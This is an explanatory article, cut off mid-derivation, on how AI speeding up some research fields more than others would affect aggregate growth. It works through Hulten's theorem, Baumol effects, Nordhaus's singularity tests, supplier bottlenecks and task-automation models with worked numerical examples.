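# How uneven AI acceleration across research fields affects economic growth in multi-sector models

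## Research speed, spending shares and aggregate growth

Multi-sector growth models are used to calculate how fast an economy grows when technical progress differs across its industries, goods or tasks. Economists have long used them to explain why workers move from farms and factories to services. More recently, economists have applied the same equations to artificial intelligence (AI), which may speed up research in some fields far more than in others.

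AI may speed up research more in some fields than in others because researchers in different fields spend their time differently. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that a very capable AI could multiply progress enormously where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics or software design. It might speed up progress only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work.

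Suppose AI makes software research ten times as fast, so that programmers get a decade's worth of better algorithms, compilers and databases every year. Drug research barely speeds up, because clinical trials still have to wait to see whether patients get better. Energy and factory research barely speed up either, because engineers must build a pilot plant before they can learn what is wrong with it. How much the growth of the whole economy rises depends on how much people spend on software, what happens to that spending once software is cheap, and whether better software eventually speeds up the other kinds of research.

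### Productivity and substitution

Economists usually measure technical progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the output that an industry or country gets per unit of combined labour and capital. If a firm makes 3% more this year with 1% more labour and capital, its TFP has grown by about 2%. Growth models usually treat successful research in a field as a rise in the TFP of the industry that the field serves. Better programming methods, for example, give more software per programmer and per computer. Pairing each field with one industry is a simplification, since software research also benefits firms outside the software industry. Many published models simplify further by pooling biology, energy and manufacturing into a single residual category.

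When a productivity gain makes a product cheaper, the effect on the whole economy depends on how buyers respond. The elasticity of substitution (σ) is roughly the percentage by which purchases of one good rise relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of software halves relative to everything else. If σ = 1, people buy twice as much software for each unit of other goods, and the ratio of software spending to other spending does not change. If σ = 0.5, they buy 41% more, and the spending ratio falls by 29%. If σ = 2, they buy four times as much, and the spending ratio doubles.

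Economists call goods complements when σ is below one, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital with free scheduling software still needs nurses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones call this kind of production "weak link" because the scarcest essential tasks limit total output.

### Hulten's theorem

A sector's spending share is the fraction of total spending, or of gross domestic product (GDP), that goes to it. These shares supply the weights in the standard rule for adding sectors up. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that in a competitive economy aggregate TFP growth equals the sum of the sectors' TFP growth rates, each multiplied by the sector's sales divided by GDP. Economists now call this Hulten's theorem. When every sector sells only to final buyers, sales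 over GDP is simply the spending share, and the rule becomes

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

where g is aggregate TFP growth, sᵢ is the spending share of sector i, and gᵢ is its TFP growth.

A sector with 5% of spending that gets 1% more out of the same workers and machines produces extra goods worth 0.05% of GDP at current prices. Moving a few of those workers to other sectors would change the mix of goods but not the total value, because under competition the last worker adds equal value in every sector. A sector's technical importance doesn't affect this calculation, so electricity and restaurants would have equal weights if they had equal sales. This result does not hold for large changes.

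Hulten's weights use sales because most sectors also sell to one another. If software firms sell goods worth 3% of GDP to households and another 4% to other firms, their weight is 7%, and the weights across all sectors add up to more than one. Hulten explains that extra output of such a good goes partly to final buyers and partly to other producers, who then make more themselves and pass some of that on to further producers. The sales weight includes all of these effects.

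One problem with applying the rule to AI is that it holds labour and capital fixed, whereas a richer economy invests part of its gain in new machines. In earlier work on US data for 1948–66, Hulten found that productivity accounted for 34% of output growth by the conventional measure, but nearly 64% once he counted the extra capital that productivity had made possible.

The other problem is that today's weights are accurate only for small changes, because a large change shifts the weights as it unfolds. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, found that allowing for this shift almost triples the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Buyers could not easily replace oil, so as it grew scarce its share of spending rose, and each further loss of supply reduced output by more than the original weight implied. If software became cheap,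 its share of spending would fall instead.

### From research effort to technology

Hulten's rule takes each sector's TFP growth as given. To connect it with the speed of research, economists use an idea production function, an equation that turns research effort and existing knowledge into new technology. A common version is

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort (for instance, the effective number of researchers) and α is a constant. If β is zero, a research team of fixed size produces constant growth, and a team ten times the size produces ten times the growth. If β is above zero, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder to find.

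Historical evidence strongly suggests that β is above zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports rising research effort and sharply falling research productivity across industries, products and firms. In the 2017 version, Bloom and colleagues estimate that US research effort has increased by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while TFP growth was stable or declining. At that rate, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain its growth rate. Models in which steady growth requires steadily growing research effort are called semi-endogenous growth models. In these models, long-run TFP growth equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β.

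Suppose that in such a model β = 3, close to the estimate for the US economy as a whole, and that TFP has been growing at a steady 1.5% a year. If research effort jumps tenfold overnight and then grows at its old pace, TFP growth immediately rises to 15%. It falls to about 5% after five years, 3.5% after ten and 2.4% after twenty, on its way back to 1.5%. Technology ends up about 2.2 times (the cube root of ten) as advanced as it would otherwise have been, which is a very large gain, but the long-run growth rate does not change. Benjamin Jones likewise concludes, for both economic growth and computer chips, that a surge in AI capabilities will probably speed up progress more at first than later on.

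Writers on AI often describe the same property with a different number, the returns to research, r. This is the percentage gain in a technology from a 1% rise in cumulative research effort, meaning all the research ever done in the field. Adding up the equation above over time makes A proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, so r equals 1/β. A β of 3, for example, corresponds to an r of one third. Estimates of r vary widely between fields, and those for computer chips are among the highest.

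### Research, production and spillovers

The claim that AI "speeds up software" can have several meanings, and people who disagree about AI's effect on growth are sometimes just using different ones.

AI can speed up production. Suppose a coding assistant raises TFP in software firms by 10%, and those firms account for 5% of spending. Hulten's theorem implies that national output rises by about 0.5%. Once every firm has adopted the assistant, growth returns to its old rate, unless the assistant itself keeps improving.

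AI can also speed up research, which acts like an increase in S in the idea production function. TFP then grows faster until diminishing returns offset the gain. Aghion and colleagues use separate sets of equations to model machines taking over tasks in making goods and in finding ideas.

In a review of the literature on AI and growth, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating all of production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. Much popular writing on self-improving AI suggests instead that automating research matters more. Production and research are harder to separate in software, where programmers can use the same assistant to write a payroll system and to test a new search algorithm.

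A spillover is progress in one field that makes research in another more productive. Better software for predicting how molecules behave could let chemists discard bad drug candidates sooner. TFP in the drug industry would then grow faster, and the effect on aggregate growth would depend on the drug industry's weight, not on how much people spend on software.

This is different from a drug company paying less for its accounting software. Hulten's sales weight for the software sector already includes the cheaper accounting software but not the better drug research, so a modeller has to write a separate equation for the research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds its model around links of this sort between research sectors and adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research.

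### A two-sector example

Consider an economy with a fast sector, such as software, and a slow sector covering everything else. Both use only labour, workers move freely between them, and competition keeps prices equal to costs. Neither sector's research helps the other's. The two products are complements, with σ = 0.5.

The fast sector starts with 5% of spending. That is a little more than information technology's share of US value added since 1985, which Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, charts at between 3 and 4.5%. TFP in the slow sector grows 1% a year throughout. In the fast sector it grows 10% a year without AI and 40% a year with it. (All rates here are continuous, so ten years at 10% multiply productivity by about 2.72.)

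Growth rises fourfold, from 10% to 40%, while research speed in the plain case rises tenfold. The difference is a rough allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The allowance is probably too small, because holding growth at 40% for a decade takes research effort that keeps rising.

By Hulten's rule, aggregate growth on the first day is the average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by their initial spending shares. Without AI, it is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45% a year. With AI, it is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%, about double.

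But the weights start to move at once. When workers can change sectors freely, wages are the same in both, so relative prices fall exactly as fast as relative productivity rises. If productivity in the fast sector doubles relative to the slow one, the relative price of its product halves. Buyers then take 2^σ times as much of it, and relative spending on it changes by a factor of 2^σ ÷ 2, which is 2^(σ−1). The general formula is

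(fast share ÷ slow share) = (starting ratio of shares) × (relative productivity)^(σ−1)

with relative productivity set to one at the start. Ngai and Pissarides (2007), in *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth*, derive this formula for any number of sectors, with mobile capital as well as mobile labour. When σ is below one the exponent is negative, and the faster a sector improves, the faster its share shrinks. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after a 1967 paper by William Baumol.

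With the AI acceleration, the fast sector's relative productivity grows by a factor of about 49 over ten years. Since σ − 1 is −0.5, the ratio of spending shares falls by a factor of √49 = 7, leaving the fast sector with roughly 0.7% of spending. Aggregate growth is then about 1.29%.

Without the acceleration, relative productivity rises only 2.5-fold and the fast sector keeps 3.2% of spending. Aggregate growth is also about 1.29%, because this sector, growing at 10%, contributes as much as the smaller sector growing at 40% does with the acceleration.

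| Year | Fast sector's share, no AI | Fast sector's share, with AI | Aggregate growth, no AI | Aggregate growth, with AI | Output gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.45% | 2.95% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 1.9% | 1.36% | 1.76% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.7% | 1.29% | 1.29% | 5.2% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 1.19% | 1.04% | 4.1% |

The last column comes from the formula for total output when σ = 0.5. Write F and S for the two sectors' productivity relative to its starting level. Output relative to its own starting level is then

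(0.05 × F^(−0.5) + 0.95 × S^(−0.5))^(−2)

After ten years, the accelerated economy produces about 5% more than it would have without AI, and its lead never gets much larger. From then on it grows slightly more slowly than the economy without AI, because it has already made most of the gains available from cheap software, while the other economy is still gradually making them.

As F goes to infinity in the formula, output approaches 1 ÷ 0.95² times its starting level, an increase of about 11%. Even infinitely productive software could not raise output further unless the slow sector also improved.

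The technology is identical in all of these cases, so the results differ only because of σ. When σ = 1, the exponent in the share formula is zero. The fast sector then keeps its 5% of spending whatever happens to its productivity, and aggregate growth stays at 2.95% for as long as that sector's productivity grows 40% a year. The ten-year gain is about 16%, three times as large as before, and it keeps widening. When σ = 2, the two products replace each other easily, and spending shifts toward the fast sector. By the tenth year, that sector has 72% of spending, aggregate growth is 29% a year, and output is more than three times what it would have been without AI.

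The right value for software is an empirical question, and the history of computing suggests it is below one. Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. For the US economy as a whole, Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the growing sales shares of slow sectors reduced TFP growth by a total of 20 percentage points from 1948 to 2014.

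The example leaves out that people buy software and computers partly as investment goods, to make other things. In the model of Ngai and Pissarides, only the industries that make consumer goods shrink towards nothing when they improve quickly. Industries that make capital goods or intermediate inputs keep a lasting share of employment, and their progress continues to add to growth elsewhere. A fast sector that mostly equips other sectors would therefore keep more of its weight than it does in the table, and the 5% gain is best read as the result for a product that people only consume.

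The other big omission is spillovers, which matter because a small increase in the slow sector's growth can raise output as much as a large increase in the fast sector's. Suppose TFP growth stays at 10% in the fast sector but rises from 1% to 1.5% in the slow one. With σ = 0.5, output is 5.0% higher after ten years. Adding 30 percentage points to the fast sector's growth instead raises output by 5.2% over the same period. After twenty years, the gain is 10% from the slow sector's extra half point, compared with 4% from the fast sector's extra 30 points.

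## Computing since the 1950s: fast progress and a small share of spending

Computing is the best historical case of one field advancing much faster than others. For most of a century, the cost of a calculation has fallen faster than costs in any other large industry, while haircuts, school lessons and hospital stays have changed much more slowly. US income per person grew at about 2% a year before computers existed and has continued to grow at about that rate since.

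### Baumol's model of unbalanced growth

The standard explanation comes from Baumol (1967). *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* tries to explain why American cities kept running short of money, and its sector with fast productivity growth is manufacturing. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of labour went into it, so a factory can halve those hours without making the product less valuable to them. In teaching or live music, the labour is the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences would not welcome an attempt to reduce it. Baumol argued that technology determines which of these two groups an activity belongs to, and that history has little influence.

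The model has two sectors that use only labour:

slow sector: Y₁ = a × L₁

fast sector: Y₂ = b × L₂ × e^(ρt)

Here Y is output, L is the number of workers, a and b are constants, and ρ is the rate at which productivity grows in the fast sector. Wages are the same in both sectors and also rise at rate ρ. In the fast sector, productivity rises as quickly as wages, so unit cost stays constant. Productivity does not grow in the slow sector, so its unit cost rises at rate ρ without limit.

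Whether this slows the whole economy depends on the buyers. If they keep dividing their spending in the same proportions (σ = 1), they buy less and less of the slow product relative to the fast one. Baumol thought something like this had already happened to fine handmade pottery and to large stately houses. If buyers insist on having the two products in a fixed ratio, which corresponds to σ = 0, workers have to keep moving into the slow sector. Total output then grows at the rate

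ρ ÷ (1 + K × e^(ρt))

where K is the number of slow-sector workers per fast-sector worker at the start. This is Hulten's rule again, because 1 ÷ (1 + K × e^(ρt)) is the share of workers still in the fast sector. Suppose half of all workers start there and ρ is 3%. Growth is 1.5% a year at first, 0.55% after fifty years and 0.14% after a century, although the fast sector never slows down.

Baumol expected retailing and higher education to absorb a growing part of the labour force, since people want more of both as they get richer. His model, in which both sectors sell only to final buyers, leaves out some things that matter for computing. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) discusses the difficulty of measuring productivity in services and notes that firms buy many services as inputs to other products.

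### The price of computing and its share of output

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimates that the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Energy use per computation fell about as sharply. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, drew about 150 kilowatts, while a desktop machine of the mid-2010s drew about 75 watts and needed roughly a ten-trillionth as much power for each unit of computing speed.

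If buyers had responded strongly enough to falling prices, spending on computing would have come to dominate the economy, but its share in Charles Jones's chart is only 3 to 4.5%. Jones argues that although computers are everywhere, their falling prices have offset the growth in their use.

The same chart is hard to reconcile with a σ as low as 0.5. If productivity in information technology rose a hundredfold relative to everything else, the share formula with σ = 0.5 implies that the sector's spending relative to other spending would fall tenfold, taking its share from 4% to about 0.4%. The actual share has not fallen nearly that much. Even a fall from the top of Jones's range to the bottom would imply a σ of about 0.9 with the same hundredfold gain, or about 0.8 with only a tenfold gain.

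These calculations assume that demand for computing changes only because its price changes. But engineers also kept inventing new uses for computers, such as web search and video calls, which gave people new reasons to spend. The true σ for a fixed set of uses could therefore be lower than the chart suggests. The information technology industry also employs many programmers and support staff, whose productivity has risen far more slowly than that of computer chips. The industry's prices have fallen much less than the price of raw computation, so a hundredfold gain is a generous assumption for the industry as a whole.

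A stable share of around 4% is small enough to explain why such fast progress was hard to see in aggregate growth. If TFP in information technology grew 10% a year, it would add 0.4 percentage points to national TFP growth. That is large compared with actual growth, which Nordhaus puts at 1.0% a year for 2000–14, but a simultaneous slowdown in other industries could easily hide it.

Without computing, US growth might well have slowed. Jones raises the possibility that electricity, semiconductors and the internet kept it from falling below 2%. Bloom and colleagues' evidence that ideas are getting harder to find makes this plausible, although nobody can observe the twentieth century without computers. If it is right, computing could have contributed a lot to growth even though the growth rate stayed steady, and AI might be the next technology that keeps growth at its current rate.

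### Testing the Baumol effect across industries

Computing is one sector, and its share of spending might have stayed small for reasons peculiar to it. A broader test is whether slow-improving industries in general have gained spending at the expense of fast-improving ones. Nordhaus tested this in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008) using US industry data for 1948–2001. Industries with slow productivity growth clearly had rising relative prices and falling relative output. They also tended to take a growing share of spending, which reduced overall productivity growth. This last tendency matters most here, but it was only marginally statistically significant.

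In the 2017 study, Nordhaus repeated the exercise on household spending, using official data on 89 categories from 1929 to 2012. He regressed the change in each category's spending on the change in its price. If spending falls along with the price, demand is inelastic, which corresponds to σ below one. He generally found this pattern, both for the full period and for the pooled sub-periods.

Shifts in spending reduced the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, because the shares of fast and slow categories hardly moved in the last two decades of the data. Baqaee and Farhi estimated a larger effect of 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 points a year, but they measured the effect on productivity across whole industries, including what firms sell to one another.

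Nordhaus also looked separately at six information-technology categories, including telephone services, internet services and information equipment. Their combined share of household spending rose in every sub-period even as their prices fell. On its own, this suggests a σ above one, but the statistical analysis showed no consistent pattern of elastic demand. Like Jones's chart, the household data therefore don't support the idea that spending on computing collapses as it gets cheaper.

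### Testing for an approaching singularity

If demand were elastic, spending would shift towards the fast sector, but the economy could never grow faster than that sector. Explosive growth would need another source, and Nordhaus looked for one in production. In this second model, firms make a single product using labour and "information capital" (computers, software and similar equipment). People can consume the product or invest it as more information capital.

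When the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two inputs is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth in output per person tends to zero. When σ equals one, growth settles at a constant rate. When σ is above one, information capital gradually takes over production until output is nearly proportional to the quantity of capital times its quality. Each unit of capital then produces more every year, so a constant savings rate makes the capital stock grow faster and faster. In a simulation with σ = 1.25, a fixed labour force and capital that improves 10% a year, growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years.

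Nordhaus defines the singularity loosely, as the point when growth passes 20% a year. In the simulation, this happens when capital receives about 80% of national income. Under the strict definition, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which happens in models of explosive growth but not in this one.

Nordhaus then listed six signs that the US economy should display if it were on this path.

| Expected sign | US evidence | Result |
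|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above one | Estimates close to one, too imprecise to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and almost 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio of capital to output has drifted down since 1960 | Negative |
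| Information capital a rising part of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers and related equipment fell in the latest period | Positive |
| Faster TFP growth outside information technology, if statisticians undercount computer quality | No broad acceleration through 2014 | Negative |

Only two of the six signs were present, and both were weak. Nordhaus extrapolated the trend since 2000 and calculated that capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of the capital stock.

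Nordhaus included the last test because some technologists think the official statistics fail to capture a boom. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that productivity was surging because of apps and devices that nobody knew how to measure. Nordhaus agrees that the statistics understate growth in some products, such as mobile phones. But if the computers that banks and airlines buy were improving more than the statistics record, they would be producing more from the same measured inputs, and the gain would appear in their own TFP. Unmeasured gains are therefore possible only in products that people consume directly, such as free web services.

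Extrapolation is the weak part of this exercise. One commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that it rests on a fairly small amount of short-term data. The model also implies that capital's share rises slowly at first. With σ = 1.25, capital improving 10% a year and capital's share at 40%, the share rises by roughly half a percentage point a year, or somewhat more if the quantity of capital grows too. Nordhaus measured about the same rate after 2000. A slow early rise is therefore consistent with the mechanism being real, but also with the rise coming from housing or measurement problems, as some economists suspect.

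The tests are more convincing about the period they cover than about AI, because until recently computers took over parts of jobs and left people to do the rest. Jones notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Nordhaus makes a similar point with aircraft. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot eliminates any limit on it.

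Machines did automate some tasks completely. In the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once, such as the young John D. Rockefeller, were in great demand. Mechanical calculators had eliminated that demand by the early twentieth century. Such cases were too few to change the aggregate, and Jones and Tonetti find the same when they account for past automation. If AI automates whole jobs across many industries, the history of computing will be a poor guide to its effects.

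### Uneven progress among suppliers

Baumol and Nordhaus take each sector's productivity growth as given and study how much weight it gets in aggregate growth. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) argue that uneven progress also lowers productivity growth itself, by slowing innovation in industries that buy from both fast and slow suppliers. For example, a carmaker with excellent engine software but poor batteries can't design a good electric car, and better software doesn't help much until the batteries improve.

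Innovation in the United States became concentrated in computing and electronics. Between 1990 and 2010, the number of patents granted each year rose from 99,000 to 208,000, and these fields accounted for about 87,000 of the increase. Yet evidence cited by Acemoglu and colleagues in a 2023 draft suggests that output in the industries that used this technology most intensively grew no faster than in other industries and, if anything, more slowly. They add that official statistics almost certainly missed new products in the decades after the Second World War too, so mismeasurement can't easily explain why growth was slower afterwards.

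In their model, the rate at which industry i innovates is

φᵢ = H(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × h(Aⱼ))

where Aⱼ is the technology of supplier j, αᵢⱼ is that supplier's share of the industry's input costs, and H and h are increasing functions. If h flattens out as technology improves, suppliers' innovations are complements. Two suppliers that each improve by 5% then help their customer more than one that improves by 10% and one that doesn't improve at all, although the average is the same.

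To test this, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated an equation of the form

industry's TFP growth = β₁ × (average TFP growth of suppliers) + β₂ × (variance of suppliers' TFP growth) + controls

The first estimates cover 462 US manufacturing industries over six five-year periods from 1977 to 2007, with each industry's suppliers weighted by how much it spent on them. A second set adds 42 industries outside manufacturing, from 1987.

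The estimate of β₂ for manufacturing is −0.91, with a standard error of 0.12, when each industry has its own trend. It shrinks to −0.62 when larger industries get more weight. Adding the rest of the economy gives similar or larger estimates in most versions. The exception is a sales-weighted version without industry trends, where β₂ is −0.30 with a standard error of 0.28 and could easily be zero. In the preferred version, doubling the variance among an industry's suppliers is associated with TFP growth about 0.9 percentage points slower, which is large compared with the average manufacturing industry's TFP growth of 1.8% per five-year period.

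The estimates of β₁ are positive, about 0.65 in the preferred version, which means that industries gain when their suppliers improve. Computing's contribution therefore extended beyond the firms that make computers. But a supplier that improves much faster than the others raises both the average and the variance of supplier improvement, and the higher variance works against the gain from the higher average.

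The variance rose considerably over the period. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if it had stayed at its 1977–87 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in 1997–2007 as it did, and roughly as fast as in the two decades before. They also calculate the effect of cutting TFP growth by 20% in the ten fastest-growing industries and raising it in the slower half just enough to keep suppliers' average growth unchanged. Aggregate manufacturing TFP growth would then rise by 0.6 percentage points. This gain was 1.1 points in the 2023 draft, so the figure is sensitive to the details.

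Drug manufacturing is among the worst bottlenecks they identify, along with basic inorganic chemicals and electronic connectors. Makers of surgical and medical instruments are among the industries hurt most by uneven progress among their suppliers. These findings are directly relevant to the case where AI speeds up software much more than biology.

Such a correlation could arise because the same shocks hit both suppliers and customers. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to address this by using technological developments outside the United States to predict the variance, and got very similar results. They also found the pattern in patents, where prices and input quantities play no part. Still, they describe the evidence as suggestive. *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, a published reply, objects that the paper does not address the main turning points in US productivity growth, namely the slowdown of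 the early 1970s, the revival of the mid-1990s and the second slowdown of the mid-2000s. The reply attributes this problem to the paper's central manufacturing dataset.

Using the estimated equation to predict the effects of an AI boom would also be a mistake. The variance grows with the square of a supplier's lead, so with a large enough lead the equation would predict that better software reduces innovation elsewhere. The underlying model rules this out because H and h are increasing, so any improvement in any input helps at least a little. The equation is an approximation for differences of the size seen between 1977 and 2007.

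The theory predicts that aggregate productivity should grow much faster if the lagging industries catch up, because advances already made elsewhere would become useful. This prediction could matter more for AI than the estimates do. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes the three economists calling it "perhaps even rash". Their example is lithium-ion batteries, which improved enough within a few decades to make mass-produced electric cars and drones possible.

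### Which sectors weigh most today

Each field's current weight in the economy determines how much an acceleration there would initially add to growth. Jones puts software at 2% of US GDP. The other shares below are round figures for the mid-2020s, and the last column applies Hulten's rule to them.

| Sector | Approximate share of US GDP | Added aggregate growth from one extra point of TFP growth |
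|---|---|---|
| Health care | 18% | 0.18 points |
| Manufacturing | 10% | 0.10 points |
| Energy | 6% | 0.06 points |
| Software | 2% | 0.02 points |

One extra point of productivity growth in health care initially adds as much to economic growth as nine extra points in software. The categories overlap, since drug factories count as manufacturing and their products count as health spending. The manufacturing figure is value added, but Hulten's rule uses sales, which are more than twice as large relative to GDP because manufacturers buy a great deal from other firms. Energy's share rises and falls with the oil price.

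Manufacturing made up more than a quarter of US GDP in the early 1950s. Its share has since fallen, roughly as Baumol's model would predict for a sector with fast productivity growth, although import competition also contributed.

The health care figure overstates the weight of biology research. Most health spending pays for hospitals, doctors and nursing. Only about a tenth pays for prescription drugs bought at pharmacies. If faster biology research made only those drugs cheaper to produce, its weight would be about the same as software's. Faster research would have a much larger effect if it led to treatments that kept people out of hospital.

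## Bottlenecks within research and between sectors: Aghion, Jones and Jones, and Benjamin Jones

Over the past two centuries, machines have taken over most farm work, much factory work and nearly all arithmetic. Yet for most of the twentieth century, US growth and capital's share of national income stayed roughly constant. Aghion and colleagues built a model in which automation can continue indefinitely while growth and capital's share stay constant, and used it to work out what AI would have to do for growth to rise sharply. As in Baumol's model, slow tasks hold back total growth, but in this model automating a slow task makes it a fast one.

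### Automating one task after another

Output in this model comes from a long list of tasks. Machines do a fraction f of them (the automation share) and people do the rest. With K machines and L workers spread evenly over their tasks, output is

Y = A × [f × (K/f)^ρ + (1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here A is the general level of technology, K/f is the number of machines on each automated task, and L/(1 − f) is the number of workers on each remaining task. The tasks are complements, so σ is below one and ρ is negative, which means the scarcer input has the larger effect on output.

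Suppose σ = 0.5 and machines do half of the tasks, with four machines on each automated task and two workers on each of the others. Doubling the number of machines raises output by 20%, compared with 50% for doubling the number of workers.

Capital's share of income in this model equals the share of automated tasks in GDP. It depends on a race between two forces:

capital income ÷ labour income = (f ÷ (1 − f))^(1/σ) × (K ÷ L)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

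Automating more tasks raises the ratio because machines earn income from more tasks. Adding more machines per worker lowers it through the Baumol effect, where the automated tasks are the fast sector. If σ = 0.5, doubling the number of machines per worker halves the ratio, and raising the share of tasks automated, f, from 50% to about 59% restores it.

Aghion and colleagues say that economists don't know enough about how automation advances to predict which force will dominate, so they try several paths for f. On the best-known path, people automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so f approaches 100% but never reaches it. If that fraction is 1% and σ = 0.5, output per person eventually grows 2% a year even though machines never improve. This is because each remaining human task gets 1% more workers every year, and the number of these tasks limiting output falls by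 1%.

Capital's share starts at zero on this path and settles near one third. In the long run it equals (capital ÷ output)^(−(1−σ)/σ), with A set to one. For example, an economy that invests 21% of its output, grows 2% a year and loses 5% of its machines to wear each year eventually has capital worth three years of output. With σ = 0.5, capital's share is one third. Workers still earn two thirds of all income even though machines do almost everything, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. Farming and the older parts of manufacturing keep shrinking as a share of GDP, and newly automated tasks take their place.

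This outcome requires automation to be fairly slow compared with investment. In the numerical example, if people automated more than 8% of the remaining tasks each year, machines would become the scarce input. Capital's share would then approach 100%, and growth would level off at 16% a year, the fastest rate at which an economy investing 21% of its output can add machines after depreciation. AI might well automate tasks that quickly, so a century of stable shares isn't strong evidence that they will stay stable.

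The path also requires that machines never improve, which is unrealistic. In a simulation where general technology grows 2% a year and automation proceeds at the rate that keeps capital's share constant, growth speeds up throughout the 150 years of automation. Growth accelerates because better technology raises output, some of which is invested in more machines, and this feedback gets stronger as machines do more of the work. If capital grows as fast as output, the growth rate is 2% ÷ (1 − f), where f is the share of tasks that machines do. The rate is 4% when f is 50% and 10% when f is 80%.

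Aghion and colleagues come closest to matching recent US experience when they alternate thirty years of automation with thirty years of none. This pattern can produce a period with a high capital share and slow growth. But they acknowledge that other parameter values give a wide range of outcomes, so the resemblance only weakly supports the model.

### Automating research

The same list of tasks can describe research. With S researchers instead of L workers, the idea production function becomes

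growth rate of A = A^(−β) × [f × (K/f)^ρ + (1 − f) × (S/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If AI automates a batch of research tasks once and then stops, researchers on the remaining tasks are still the scarce input. As with any one-time jump in research effort, long-run growth does not change when β is above zero. If AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, the long-run growth rate does rise:

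long-run growth of A = (growth of S + fraction automated each year ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ β

With β = 3, steady TFP growth of 1.5% a year ordinarily requires research effort to grow 4.5% a year. With σ = 0.5, automating 2.25% of the remaining research tasks each year would sustain the same TFP growth with no extra researchers. Automation could therefore replace growth in the number of scientists, which cannot continue forever. TFP growth might then stay at its present rate without ever rising.

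More extreme outcomes require machines to take over all of the work, or tasks that replace each other more easily. If machines do every task in making goods, output is simply A × K, and each improvement in A permanently raises the rate at which machines can build more machines. Growth then has no upper limit, although output stays finite at every date. If σ between tasks is one, growth can become explosive even when people still do some of the work. Written with the β used above, the condition for a singularity is

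automation share in research > β × (1 − automation share in goods production)

With β = 3, close to the US estimate, the condition fails even if machines do all of the research, unless they also do more than two thirds of the work of making goods. If machines do the same fraction of both, the threshold is 75%. This supports Trammell and Korinek's view that automating research might not be enough on its own. (The original proof of this result contained an error. Phil Trammell found it and supplied a correct proof, and Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

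When σ is below one, no level of partial automation leads to a singularity in this model. If σ were above one, growth would explode from ordinary investment in machines, even without automation. Aghion and colleagues treat this as one reason to think σ is below one.

Their last example is the most relevant to uneven progress. They divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones and suppose that an AI improves its own cognitive abilities without limit. If physical tasks are essential, this has only a modest direct effect on output. Whether growth explodes depends on whether the AI can also speed up research on physical tasks:

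increase in A(physical) = A(cognitive)^γ × F(K, L)

If γ is above zero, physical technology and output also grow without limit. Setting γ to zero would remove this spillover, and a fixed ceiling on A(physical) would make the spillover useless beyond a certain point. The equations don't determine which assumption is more realistic, but Aghion and colleagues offer some reasons to expect a ceiling. The Colossus computer of 1943 made about 500,000 calculations a second, and the fastest machine of 2016 made 180 billion times as many. Power plants improved modestly over the same period, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can become.

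They are less sure whether AI would find new ideas as hard to come by as people do. If researchers struggle because nobody can learn more than a small part of what is already known, an AI that can read everything may not have that problem. But if a field is running out of easy discoveries, AI would face the same shortage. They also describe an incentive problem. If machines do the first step of each innovation and people do the second, very fast machines make every new product obsolete almost immediately. People then earn little from the second step and stop investing in it.

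### The limit on one field's speed-up

Most of these results concern the whole economy, but Benjamin Jones uses the same kind of task model to study one research field at a time. Research in a field combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution σ between them, and a lab divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as quickly as possible. The effect of AI depends on σ, the share of tasks that machines do, and how productive machines are at those tasks. Machines include all research equipment, such as microscopes, centrifuges and computers.

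Suppose machines receive a fraction s of research spending and suddenly become λ times as productive, while people stay the same. Machine work then costs 1/λ of what it did. When a lab spends its money in the best way, the cost of a unit of progress changes by the factor

[(1 − s) + s × λ^(−(1−σ))]^(1/(1−σ))

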